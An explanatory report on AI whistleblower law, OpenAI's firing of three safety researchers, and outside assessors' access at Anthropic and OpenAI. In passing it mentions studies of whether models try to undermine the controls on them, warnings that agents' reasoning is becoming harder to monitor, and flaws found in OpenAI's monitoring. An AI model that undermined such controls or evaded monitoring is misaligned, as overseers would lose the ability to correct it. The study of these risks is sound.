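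California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models. An employee may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with authority over the matter. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

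SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and brief directors and officers every quarter. Developers do not have to accept the concern or stop anything. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

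The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than California's law, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what they have done or plan to do about it. People may also go straight to a regulator, and in some circumstances to the public. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, for which the EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel. But the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, so a researcher who reports something dangerous but legal may be better protected in California.

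Federal protection in the United States is less developed. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the start of 2026. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers even when no one had broken the law, and let people who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay.

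### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The dismissals came days after news broke that executives had received e-mailed warnings about monitoring before the break-in.

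OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying employment matters are private.

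Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it offered no specifics and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was part of the job, and he suspects the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she opened a sensitive e-mail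 by accident, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

The published evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have found serious misconduct that it cannot describe without exposing secrets or inviting a lawsuit, or managers may have enforced a vague rule against people who had become inconvenient. To help resolve this, OpenAI could show an outside investigator, under a duty of confidentiality, its records of how it treated employees who had shared similar information but had not criticised the company.

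The effect of the firings on colleagues depends only partly on the reason for them. Suppose an employee thinks each frank conversation with an outside assessor carries a 1% risk of dismissal, which would mean losing $1 million in pay and shares. The employee would then see each conversation as having an expected cost of $10,000, even if that estimate of the risk is wrong. Clear rules would reduce that fear. The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, included a request that OpenAI set out how staff may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess".

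SB 53 might help an employee who raises a warning less than it seems to. As enacted, it does not list private evaluators among those an employee may report to, so a message to METR would not qualify for protection by itself. A warning to managers inside the company could qualify, but only if it met the law's test of a specific and substantial danger.

### Robinson's case for learning from nuclear power

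David Robinson left OpenAI the same week and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its framework for managing serious risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson argued that the company releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge, and that this has become too dangerous. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, which he said use "layers of redundancy" and slow planning so that an ordinary human mistake cannot cause a disaster, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wrote that AI companies lack this expertise, which exists elsewhere.

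OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had just shelved a launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is some evidence that OpenAI will stop when a model fails its tests, but Robinson's complaint was about the mistakes that its tests and planning do not anticipate.

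The nuclear industry's history only partly supports Robinson. Before Three Mile Island, the industry had backup systems and engineers who understood the danger, but it still failed to pass on Dunn's memo. After the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and circulates lessons from incidents. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute told the board of the company that owned the plant that the company's management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left.

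But a regulator with the power to stop a plant may hesitate to use it. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where Dunn's warning had begun, because they feared cracks in its reactor. They then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The commission's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. Like nuclear plants, AI companies could benefit from an inspector who can stop the work, with public scrutiny of cases where the inspector does not.

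### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have now let outsiders check their safety work. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the models' design as exceptions. Employees may otherwise talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

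In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. More detailed terms of Apollo's pilot appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

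| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Talking to employees | Freely, with a few excluded subjects | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Approved employees |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Its own report, without results on models that OpenAI has not released |
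| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Can comment publicly on how redactions affect its work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop a test or release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

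Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on its rules about which employees assessors can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. As with the agents' message board, the people who know about a problem may not be the ones in charge, so an assessor who can speak only to approved employees might never meet them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

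The restrictions serve a purpose, because an assessor might carry valuable secrets to a competitor. But Anthropic has the same worry and chose to restrict which subjects can be discussed rather than who can discuss them, so an employee does not need to be on a list before raising a concern with METR. However, Anthropic chose its own assessor, as OpenAI did, and its other assessors have much less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

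More access does not guarantee a better assessment. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days on site investigating the break-in. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents and relied on the agents' summaries. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

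None of these assessors can pull a model from release, but Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said can delay a release. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about the access it gets. METR is free to publish, which gives it influence at Anthropic because customers, investors and legislators can respond to what it reports. But publication is slow and would not have stopped a hacking test in progress.

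Some evidence suggests that companies respond to outside reviewers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot review last summer. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

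### Evidence that would show the channels work

The number of people who used a company's hotline shows very little about how well it handles warnings, because that number depends both on how many faults there are and on whether staff trust the company or are afraid to report them. A more informative record would show when each concern reached someone with authority to act, what that person decided and why, and whether anyone checked the fix. SB 53's monthly updates should already produce much of this information inside large AI companies. An outside assessor could publish totals without revealing secrets.

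Researchers could also measure retaliation by comparing the promotions, pay and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues over the following two years. They would need to include concerns that turned out to be mistaken. The Navy's flight-deck rule protects sailors who raise such concerns, and a company that protects only people who are right will discourage anyone who is unsure from speaking up.

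To test whether a reporting channel causes action, a company could set a deadline for deciding on reported concerns, introducing it in some teams before others in random order. If 30% of concerns now get a decision within a month and the deadline raised this to 50%, a trial with a little over 90 concerns in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more concerns if those from the same team tend to be treated similarly.

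Companies could also hold drills. With the board's agreement, an assessor could give a junior employee a realistic but invented warning about a test, then time how long the warning took to reach someone who could pause the test. The people receiving the warning would not know it was a drill until they had decided what to do. OpenAI's new rule about pausing after the most severe alerts would be a good one to test this way. Repeating the drill at night and in the week before a launch would show whether people follow the rule when stopping is most inconvenient.
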